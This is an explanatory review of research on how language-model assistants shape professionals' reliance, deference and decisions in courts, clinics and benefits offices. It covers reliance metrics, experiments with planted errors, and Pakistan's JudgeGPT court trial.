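# How language-model assistants affect trust, compliance and equality in institutional decisions

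## What a language-model assistant does in an institution, and how its influence is measured

A language-model assistant is a computer program that reads and writes ordinary text on request. Judges, doctors, caseworkers, recruiters and government officials now use such programs when deciding people's cases. Researchers study whether this help changes what the professional decides, how much authority the professional keeps with the people affected, and whether those people accept the outcome and act on it. They also study who gains and loses, and whether existing inequalities grow or shrink.

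The core of the program is a language model. Developers train it on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, a fragment of a word at a time, and then train it further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, is the best-known example. This process does not guarantee that the model's statements are true, and a false statement can be as fluent and confident as a correct one. Many professional products therefore add a search step, in which software retrieves passages from a collection of statutes, medical guidelines or case notes. The model then writes an answer based on those passages and lists them as sources. This helps, but an answer can still depart from the passages it cites.

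In an assistant role, the model informs, summarises, drafts or recommends, and a person remains formally responsible for the decision. A system that issues parking fines without human review is not acting as an assistant.

### One benefits case, from file to letter

Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury applies for a disability benefit. His file contains 140 pages of forms, payslips, doctors' letters and a physiotherapist's notes. The caseworker deciding his claim can use a language model in four ways. She can ask it to find information, such as the rule on how long a condition must last to count. She can also ask it to summarise the file, draft the letter telling him the outcome and the reasons, or recommend a decision on whether he qualifies.

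Only the recommendation looks like advice, but the other uses can also influence her decision. If a search finds the general rule but misses an exception for relapsing conditions, she will apply the wrong test to the right facts. If the summary omits the physiotherapist's note that the man cannot sit for more than twenty minutes, she won't consider that fact unless she goes back to the notes, and nothing in a smooth one-page summary prompts her to do that. When a refusal is already drafted with its reasons in order, she can sign it in a minute but might need an hour to examine its reasoning.

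*From Curiosity to Capability* (Reboot Democracy, 2026) describes a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria who wrote a court report about a child with ChatGPT's help. The worker had no training in AI and did not notice that the text played down signs of danger.

How the caseworker uses the output matters as much as the output itself. She may check it before it takes effect, which is called human review and is now required by some laws, or she may not have time to. She may also follow the advice mainly when it fits what she already believes, including stereotypes, which researchers call selective adherence. She then gives a recommendation to refuse a claim much more weight if she already suspects the claimant of exaggerating.

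When the letter reaches the applicant, his reaction depends partly on the caseworker's perceived authority, which is how competent and entitled to decide she seems to him. Her perceived authority may fall if he learns that she used AI. Researchers call the drop in trust or rated competence a disclosure penalty. He may attend the reassessment that the letter orders, ignore it, or appeal. Inequality can arise at any stage of this process. The model may handle a file in broken English worse than one that a lawyer prepared, and an applicant with a friend who knows the rules is more likely to appeal.

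### Attitudes and behaviour

Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, whereas reliance is behaviour. A professional relies on a model when she follows its output in her decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental papers on people who decide with AI advice, and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right advice. A caseworker with sixty files due by Friday, for example, can distrust the tool and follow it anyway. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, write that reliance is shaped by trust and also by motives such as saving time and reducing workload. A poll in which doctors say they are sceptical of AI is therefore weak evidence of whether they follow its advice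 when they prescribe.

Compliance, the last step in the chain, means that the people affected follow a decision, for example by taking a prescribed treatment or obeying a court order. Legitimacy is their belief that the institution has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed. People can comply without holding that belief. The warehouse worker may attend his reassessment because he needs the money, even though he regards the office as a sham.

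Researchers can measure compliance using attendance records or filled prescriptions. To measure legitimacy and perceived authority, they have to ask people, often in vignette experiments, where participants judge invented written cases. These participants have nothing at stake in the outcome, so they may not behave as they say they would.

### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both can be expressed as rates, but researchers do not all use the same denominator.

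As an example with invented numbers, suppose the caseworker must grant or refuse each of 100 applications. For each one, she writes down her own view, sees the model's recommendation, and then decides. A panel of experts later establishes the right answers.

| Model's recommendation | Her first view | Her final decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (she switches) | 12 |
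| Right | Wrong | Wrong (she holds) | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (she holds) | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (she switches) | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

The model is wrong in 20 cases, and her final decision matches it in 14 of them, so her over-reliance rate is 14/20, or 70%. The model is right in 80 cases, and she goes against it in 8 of them, so her under-reliance rate is 8/80, or 10%. Based on these rates, she seems to accept almost anything the model recommends.

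In ten of those fourteen cases, though, she had already reached the same wrong answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an experimental paper on AI advice, counts only the cases in which the person's first answer and the model's answer differ. By that method, her over-reliance across the same hundred files is 4/10 and her under-reliance is 8/20, both 40%. Of the papers Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten judged reliance by final decisions alone and ten took the person's first answer into account. Counting only disagreements is the better way to measure whether a model changes decisions, because it leaves out the errors she would have made anyway. However, it misses any confidence she gained when the model confirmed her mistake.

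Plain accuracy leaves out more information than either method. She was right in 70 cases alone and in 78 with the model, which would have scored 80 by itself. Her net gain of eight comes from twelve errors that she corrected with the model, minus four applicants' cases that she got right alone but wrong with the model.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology on multiple-choice questions. The physicians answered alone, saw a model's answer with its cited sources, and then kept or revised their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's right answer 64.3% of the time, an under-reliance rate of 35.7%. Physicians who had been right rejected the model's wrong answer 64.6% of the time, an over-reliance rate of 35.4%.

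The over-reliance figure comes from only 48 decisions and averages two situations with very different results. Physicians kept their own correct answer in 8 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one cited source backed the model's wrong answer, and in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no such backing. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because a physician already half persuaded by the model's answer may be more likely to find support for it in a source.

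Counting disagreements also requires people to record an answer before they see the advice. Twenty of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected such an answer. Offices often do not, and a caseworker who opens a file by reading its summary has no earlier view to compare with it. Another concern is that the participants in 20 of the 22 papers were lay people or paid online workers, not professionals doing their own jobs.

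Over-reliance is even harder to count when the output is text, because text can be partly correct, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. It is unclear what counts as over-reliance on a summary that is accurate but omits something it should have included. Researchers can test the influence of summaries and drafts more crudely by randomly choosing which files professionals decide with the model and which without, then comparing the decisions. If the two groups of decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the model had an influence, even if the professionals believed it didn't.

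### Automation bias

Over-reliance is measured by counting errors. One explanation for these errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. It produces errors of commission, as when the caseworker follows the model's recommendation to refuse a claim even though a doctor's letter in the file contradicts it. It also produces errors of omission, as when she overlooks the physiotherapist's remark because the summary did not mention it.

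The idea comes from aviation. In the 1990s Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in highly automated cockpits and looked for both kinds of error, which they attributed to pilots using automated cues instead of searching vigilantly for information. A NASA study, *Automation*, compared performance on identical events with and without an automated aid, and found that the aid caused errors of omission but modestly improved performance on the other events.

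The aviation results do not transfer automatically, because a pilot can look up an instrument's correct reading, while a disputed disability claim may have no correct answer to look up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnosis, but adds that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Language models may make the bias worse. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that assertive phrasing and displayed citations lead users to mistake polish for reliability. Professionals can also follow a wrong answer for reasons other than automation bias. A physician who reads the sources carefully and is persuaded of something false has made a different kind of error, which a reminder to check the output would not have prevented.

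### How common the use is

The best figures for courts come from the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 502 from 1,738 federal judges and received 112 replies in December 2025. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* says the researchers know of no earlier random-sample survey of federal judges' AI use. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any.

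Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Only 4.5% said they used AI to inform decisions, and 1.8% (two judges) said they used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases. These low figures understate AI's influence on decisions, because a judge who uses an AI tool to find precedents has let it affect the decision, even if the judge would not report using AI to inform decisions.

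With 112 replies, the survey has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, which doesn't account for the fact that judges with strong feelings on the subject may have been more likely to reply. Fifteen judges reported using a listed tool but then ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Judges reported somewhat more use by their clerks and staff (39.8% for legal research) than by themselves, and a few admitted that they did not know about AI use in their own chambers.

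Use in medicine is heavier. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US physicians reported at least one AI application in their practice. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. Summarizing medical research was the most common application, reported by 39%, while 28% reported chart summaries and 17% reported help with diagnosis. The survey covered AI in general, so some of this use does not involve language models.

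Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reports Gallup polling in which 43% of US public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year by the end of 2025, up from 17% in mid-2023. About half of those users did so several times a week or more. McCue (2026), in *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials' AI Use*, reports that nearly two-thirds of participants at an organisation that trains public servants in AI said they had no workplace experience with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The two findings may not conflict, since people who sign up for a course are probably those who feel they need one.

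### Five views of the effects

Researchers and practitioners disagree about the effects of using these assistants. Some hold that professionals defer to the model and adopt its errors, so a signed decision reflects less of the signer's own judgment than it appears to. Others hold that professionals keep their judgment and decide better with the model's help, and they can cite a trial of AI assistance in Pakistani courts. Another concern is that people who learn that their doctor or judge used AI may trust that person less and be less willing to follow the decision.

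Some argue that assistants entrench inequality, because errors do the most harm to the people least able to contest them and the benefits go to those already well served. Others argue that assistants reduce inequality by giving weaker professionals and neglected clients a quality of help that used to be scarce and expensive.

Much of the disagreement is about three factual questions: whether a summary or draft can influence a decision without containing any advice, whether training, design and legal duties can keep the professional's judgment independent, and whether experimental results also hold in real courts, clinics and benefits offices.

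## The case that professionals defer to the model

On this view, the caseworker's signature on a refusal letter is misleading about who decided. The decision was still hers to make, but the model's answer was on the screen before she had worked out her own. It read well and she had no particular reason to doubt it, so she accepted it. If she handles most of her files this way, the model in effect decides most of her claims.

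*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this could happen. Psychologists often divide thinking into quick intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add AI as an external System 3 and distinguish two ways of using it. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over a defined task, as with a calculator, and keeps reasoning about the problem. In cognitive surrender, the person adopts the AI's answer as their own with hardly any scrutiny.

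A caseworker who asks a model for the dates of every hospital visit in a file is offloading. If she asks it whether the applicant qualifies and copies the reply into the decision box, she has surrendered the decision, and she may not notice the difference. Shaw suggests, in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), that people slip from offloading into surrender when they come to trust a tool that does well on structured tasks and then use it for tasks where it does worse.

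The worry that professionals defer to machines is older than language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article on the use of these models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted a mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% they gave heart drugs or blood thinners that the patient did not need. The study involved real patients, unlike most of the newer evidence.

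Chatbots answer a much wider range of questions than earlier machines did. An electrocardiogram machine, for example, only reads electrocardiograms. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw points out that a human expert knows one field and is often unavailable. Human advice also tends to come with hesitations and qualifications, which prompt the listener to weigh it. A chatbot is available at any hour, covers any subject and rarely expresses doubt.

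### Why a professional might stop reasoning

Fluency is a fair guide to competence in people. A doctor who is guessing at a diagnosis, for example, tends to hesitate. It is a less reliable guide with language models, because their errors are as fluent as their correct answers. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. Some assistants also display a chain of reasoning before the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that human-like features of this kind make a system appear to have the relevant mental abilities, and so make it seem reasonable to defer to it.

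However, there is little evidence that fluency causes this deference. Neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues compared a fluent wrong answer with a clumsily worded one. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) considered it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely in doctors, but found no study that tested this directly.

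Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, is a different mechanism, and it would affect even a professional who thought the model was mediocre. Suppose the caseworker reads "condition likely to resolve within six months" before opening the file. She then looks for reasons to move away from six months, whereas a colleague who hadn't seen the prediction would ask how long back injuries like this one last.

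The order in which a professional sees the file and the model's answer matters a great deal, because one who reads the file first anchors on her own impression. Goh and colleagues gave physicians access to GPT-4 for difficult diagnoses and found that it barely helped them. According to Sánchez, one explanation they proposed was that the physicians had anchored on their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. They did not test that explanation, but anchoring is still a reason to expect deference mainly in offices where the software shows its answer before anyone has looked at the case.

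Another factor is the effort of checking, which depends on what the model has produced. Sánchez contrasts image-reading software with diagnostic advice. If a program circles a patch on a scan, the radiologist can re-examine it in seconds. If a model writes a paragraph concluding that the patient has a rare kidney disease, the doctor has to work through the case to check it, which is the effort she hoped to save. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify.

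To be sure that a model's one-page summary omits nothing important from a 140-page file, a caseworker has to read the whole file. If her office has raised her caseload because summaries save time, she no longer has time to do that.

The last proposed mechanism is a weaker sense of responsibility. Psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility when people feel less responsible for a task because they share it with others. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the registry entry for a trial with doctors in Pakistan, lists this as a likely cause of uncritical acceptance, along with fatigue and overconfidence in technology. A caseworker who wrongly overrules the model bears the blame alone, but if she follows it and is wrong, she can share the blame with the supplier and the manager who bought it.

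Marcoccia and colleagues cite work from 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their over-reliance on automated aids. Legal liability may not have the same effect, because a doctor, as Sánchez notes, may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a right one.

### A chatbot with planted mistakes

To test whether people surrender, Shaw and Nave used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people immediately think it costs 10.

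Across three experiments, 1,372 people each answered seven such problems. Most had ChatGPT embedded in the page and could choose whether to use it. For each problem, hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, a laboratory study of 359 people, those with a chatbot consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right, while people with one got 71.0% right when the chatbot was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with a chatbot had an average confidence of 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone, and their confidence did not fall reliably among those who happened to receive more wrong answers.

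The 80% figure includes many people who would have given the wrong answer anyway, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that intuition supplies. Most counts of over-reliance have this problem. Shaw and Nave did not record people's answers before they consulted the chatbot, but their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how often the advice caused the error. Wrong advice cut accuracy by 14.3 points across all problems, although people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of them. If the chatbot had no effect when people did not consult it, accuracy on the problems where they did fell by 14.3 divided by 0.528, or about 27 points. So in roughly 27 of every 100 consultations that returned a wrong answer, the person would otherwise have answered correctly. That is far below 80, but still a lot for problems that a person can check in a few seconds.

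The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants a limit of 30 seconds per problem. The time limit lowered their accuracy, but it did not make them follow wrong advice more often once they had asked for it (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). If people deferred because checking takes time, the limit should have increased that rate. One reading is that few people were checking the advice even without a limit.

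Money and feedback had more effect. In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, while the other participants rejected 20.0%.

| Problems answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
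| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The people in the bottom row could evidently spot many of the errors once they had a reason to look, but wrong advice still left them 19 points below their own score on a problem they solved without the chatbot. Because the reward and the feedback always came together, their effects can't be separated. This gap is important for offices, where a caseworker may care a great deal about getting a claim right but gets no immediate feedback when she refuses someone who qualified. She may learn of the mistake months later through an appeal, or never.

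Trust in AI predicted reliance on it in this study, though it is often a poor predictor. In the first experiment, when people asked the AI for an answer and it was wrong, those one standard deviation higher on a scale of trust in AI had about three and a half times the odds of following it. People who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers.

All of this evidence comes from puzzles done in a single sitting, with no consequences for anyone else. A judge reading a brief, by contrast, has years of training in the subject and a reputation to protect. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that the laboratory setting may limit how far their results apply elsewhere.

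### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Professionals often do their best work by delaying a decision until they know more. A doctor orders another test, or a caseworker writes to the physiotherapist before ruling on a claim. A professional who always has a plausible answer available may stop noticing when she doesn't know enough to decide. Marcoccia and colleagues set out to measure this.

Researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked details that online text seldom mentions, so the model they used nearly always made something up. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they did not know.

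In the first experiment, people without AI did so on 36% of questions, and people who could consult it did so on 6%. A repeat with stored wrong answers, which ruled out technical failures, gave 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the page without people asking for it, as it now does in many search engines, and the rates were 35% and 1%.

When no money was at stake in the film quiz, people working alone answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while people with AI answered only 9.2% correctly, although they attempted more. Some people with AI must therefore have dropped answers they knew or could have reached, rather than just guessing at questions they would otherwise have left blank. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, people with AI rated theirs at 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it.

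Three of the experiments also tested whether a penalty for errors would restore caution, by paying some participants 10 cents for a correct answer and charging them 10 cents for a wrong one. In the experiment that repeated this rule at every question, the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8% among people with AI and from 32% to 41% among people without it. The researchers had predicted that the penalty would have less effect on people with AI, but it made both groups somewhat more cautious by similar amounts, so people with AI could still hold back.

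Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in arguing that, because the advice was usually wrong, the deference cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions to defeat the model. Many people have found that a chatbot knows more about films than they do, and someone who follows its advice for that reason is acting reasonably on the information she has, even though she does worse as a result. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether people would give up answering "I don't know" to the same degree if the advice were usually correct, which is closer to what a professional with a good assistant faces.

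### Radiologists and physicians given wrong advice

Sánchez describes a study, done before language models were common in clinics, in which Dratsch and colleagues tested whether expertise protects people from deferring to AI. The 27 radiologists who took part read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Beside each image they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, though no such product existed. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

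| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were good. When they were bad, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got over half of the images wrong. An institution that observed its staff only when the system was working would therefore see no reason to prefer experienced staff over beginners.

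These figures overstate what would happen in a screening clinic. Real systems err far less often than 12 times in 40, as Sánchez points out, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings. The columns also compare readings made with right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how many of these images the radiologists would have misjudged without any suggestion.

In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This suggests that part of what people call automation bias is the ordinary weight that uncertain people give to advice. Those who worry about deference can accept this and still argue that AI advice is more readily available, since a radiologist may well have a program to advise her on every image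 but does not have a senior colleague to do so.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

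Assessors graded the answers without knowing which group each physician belonged to. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025), the trial's advance registration, specified that physicians would earn points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, while those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians given flawed advice also named the correct top diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

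The averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap on the altered cases was about 23 points. This may understate the effect on physicians who read the bad advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

Both groups had ChatGPT, however, so the trial shows only how much errors lowered scores among doctors who already have an assistant. It cannot show whether those doctors would have done better without one, and people who cite it as evidence that AI makes doctors worse are misreading it. All the doctors were also trained, so the trial cannot show how much the 20-hour course helped. (In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 trained physicians, accuracy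 ratings shown with the advice raised scores by 7.6 points.) The scores also cannot distinguish a doctor who accepted the wrong diagnosis without reading it from one who examined it and found it convincing.

### Whether it is a mistake to defer to a better judge

Patients follow their doctors' advice without redoing the diagnosis, and people don't usually call that surrender. If a model is right more often than a professional, she will be right more often if she follows it, and her habit of deferring will benefit the people whose cases she decides. Nave concedes in an interview with The Capitol Forum that surrender is sensible when the AI is right, and that it often is.

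Good evidence supports the objection. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another trial in Pakistan, this one with a group that did not use AI. Among the 58 trained physicians who finished it, those with a language model scored 71.4% on their cases, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who were using it. On those cases, a doctor who copied the model's answer would typically have done better than one who thought about whether to accept it. Medical Economics reports on an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* that goes further, suggesting that physicians who oversee a superior AI might make care worse for patients.

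That trial also casts some doubt on the idea that errors on the scale of those planted in the other trial would wipe out the benefit of AI. Doctors who received advice with planted errors in half of their cases scored 73.3%, well above the 42.6% scored by doctors who had no AI. The comparison is loose because the two trials enrolled different doctors.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people given a chatbot rigged to be wrong about half the time still averaged about 51% correct, against 46% for people without it, because its right answers helped more than its wrong ones hurt. The advantage disappeared among participants who received rewards and feedback (63.3% with the chatbot, 64.2% without), who were presumably reasoning harder on their own. The assistants professionals use should be right far more than half the time, though how often they would need to be right before deferring to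 them helps on balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does in a given office.

Professionals often don't defer when they should, which is a more damaging problem for the view. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone reached 92%. The physicians would have scored much higher if they had simply followed the model. Similarly, according to Marcoccia and colleagues, people typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice.

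These results don't quite conflict with Shaw and Nave's. Their participants did not use the chatbot on nearly half of the problems, and in the second experiment 170 of the 485 used it at most once. Deference was strong only when participants had consulted it. The doctors whose recommendations contained planted errors had recommendations available for each case, whereas Goh and colleagues suspected that their physicians had prompted the model badly. On this evidence, the claim that the model in effect decides is most credible for tools that give professionals a finished answer, and much weaker for general chatbots that they have to open and question.

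In reply to the objection, those who hold the view also note that institutions keep a person in the process partly to catch the model's errors. Shaw and Nave's participants followed right answers 93% of the time and wrong ones 80% of the time, so their scrutiny did little to separate the two. If they had been reviewers in a benefits office, the system would have been scarcely more accurate than the model alone, while the office believed it had a safeguard. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that human review is not always effective and consistent. It can be rational for a caseworker to defer to a more accurate model on each file, but this can leave nobody looking for the files the model gets wrong. The rise in confidence makes this worse, because a reviewer who feels surer has less reason to ask for a second opinion.

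Long-term deference may also erode the skill professionals need to judge when to stop deferring. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, not language models. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez appraises, followed 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics introduced software that flags possible growths. In procedures done without the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall.

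## The case that professionals keep their judgment and decide better

Professionals can also do harm by overruling a model. Suppose the model correctly applies the exception for relapsing conditions, but the caseworker overrules it because she remembers only the general rule. The warehouse worker loses his benefit, as he would have if she had followed a wrong recommendation. He probably never learns why, and nobody counts his case as a failure involving AI.

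People who are more hopeful about assistants point out that judges, doctors and caseworkers make plenty of mistakes without AI, often because they have too little time or too many rules to remember. On this view, trained staff use a model for limited jobs, such as finding a statute or tidying a draft, and make the decision themselves. They reject many of its suggestions, and the ones they accept are right more often than wrong, so the people they serve end up better off. The biggest remaining problem is that staff still reject too much good advice.

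Supporters of this view can also object that researchers who study deference tend to plant the errors themselves, as in the trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. It would be fairer to put a reasonable tool into a working institution and see what happens.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

The largest test of that kind also took place in Pakistan. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, from 118 district courts. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial courts had 1.86 million cases pending in 2024.

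The researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models, with the country's judicial academy. It searches 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes before answering, and cites its sources in footnotes that the judge can open. The researchers randomly assigned judges to three groups.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT account | Course | When the course ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in court work | Three waves, starting March 2024, September 2024 and February 2025 |
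| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | February to April 2025 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general | February to April 2025 |

The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with homework. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting with the tool, and their teachers kept reminding them to check its answers against the sources.

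The course greatly increased use. Forty weeks after getting their accounts, judges with targeted training had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, while those with generic training had sent fewer than 50. The gap is wider in the totals for the whole study, but many of the judges with targeted training had held their accounts for almost a year longer.

About 55% of the control group members who answered a follow-up survey said they often used generative AI in their judicial work. The experiment therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever tools judges could find for themselves, rather than with no AI at all.

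### Where the 6.3% comes from

Pakistan publishes court statistics by district, so the researchers could not count each judge's cases. They calculated the share of each district's judges who were in the first wave of targeted training, in spring 2024, and checked whether resolved cases rose more that year in districts with a higher share, after adjusting for the national trend and the number of judges and vacancies.

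A district whose judges had all taken the course would resolve an estimated 9,239 more cases a year. In the median district, about 20% of judges had taken it, so the estimated gain is 0.20 × 9,239, or 1,848 cases. The average district resolves about 29,200 cases a year, so this is an increase of 6.3%. The 1,848 figure is for one district, though Pakistan Today's *AI use in trial courts raised disposals by 6pc* (2026) reports it as the gain for the country's trial courts.

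Several checks support the finding. Districts with many first-wave judges looked much like the others beforehand, and the estimate holds when the researchers leave out any one region. They also randomly reassigned the treatment 1,000 times, and the real estimate was far from the estimates this produced.

Even so, the 6.3% does not come from comparing the three groups in the table, because the court statistics end in December 2024, before the generic-training and control groups had started. The figure therefore cannot separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the course. It also depends partly on who signed up. The researchers randomised judges who had volunteered, but districts with more volunteers would tend to have a higher share of trained judges, and courts in those districts may have been improving anyway.

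The effect is also surprisingly large. If untrained judges kept their old pace, each trained judge must have resolved about 32% more cases (6.3% divided by 20%). Judges with targeted training logged in about three times a fortnight over their first 40 weeks, which seems too little to explain that increase. The measure leaves out the 492 judges who took the course that autumn, and they may account for some of it.

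Another possible explanation is that 2024 was unusual. Cases closed nationally rose by half, from 3.3 million to almost 5 million, and most of the rise was in criminal cases. JudgeGPT cannot have caused more than a small part of that. If the main cause was stronger in districts with many trained judges, some of the effect attributed to JudgeGPT came from that cause.

Case resolution was also not among the primary outcomes the researchers registered in advance, although their plan mentioned reducing backlogs as an aim. JudgeGPT may well have helped courts resolve more cases, but the size of the gain is much less certain than the narrow margin of error implies. The estimate that the tool saved the courts about $38 for every dollar it cost is similarly uncertain.

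### Whether the rulings got worse

A court can clear its backlog by deciding cases carelessly. Mehmood and colleagues looked for signs of this in the appeal rate, which averaged about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. At median exposure to the training, the rate was about 0.17 per 1,000 lower, less than 1% of the average. This fall is not statistically significant after the strictest corrections, so the safest conclusion is that appeals did not noticeably rise.

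However, appeals are a weak measure of quality. A litigant needs money and time to appeal, and usually a lawyer who has spotted the mistake. A tenant who loses her home because the judge relied on an overturned precedent may never find out. The rate at which higher courts reverse the rulings would be more informative, but the researchers expect that data to take several years.

They also collected about 4,000 rulings that judges had written before and after the course and submitted as coursework, so the rulings may not be typical. Detection software classed 15% of the control group's text as AI-generated, and the estimated share was 8.5 percentage points higher among judges who used JudgeGPT after targeted training. Length and readability barely changed. Rulings cited an estimated three or so fewer statutes and precedents, from an average of seven, but the estimate is too imprecise to show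 a real decline.

The researchers measured quality by having a language model compare earlier and later rulings by the same judge, without labels showing which was which. The model rated the later ruling higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers graded a sample of the same pairs. Their choices matched the model's about 71% of the time, almost as often as they matched each other's (73%). The improvement is statistically uncertain, and better prose may explain much of it, since the grading criteria included clarity and presentation as well as legal reasoning.

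The researchers found no clear change in bias either. A model scored each ruling from 0 to 3 for language biased against women, and separately for language biased in favour of Islam. With targeted training, the gender score rose by 0.009 and the religion score fell by 0.03. But the margin of error for the gender score is about 0.15 either way, more than half of the control group's average of 0.26, so the study could have missed a moderate change. The scores also measure only wording, not whether women or religious minorities lost more of their cases.

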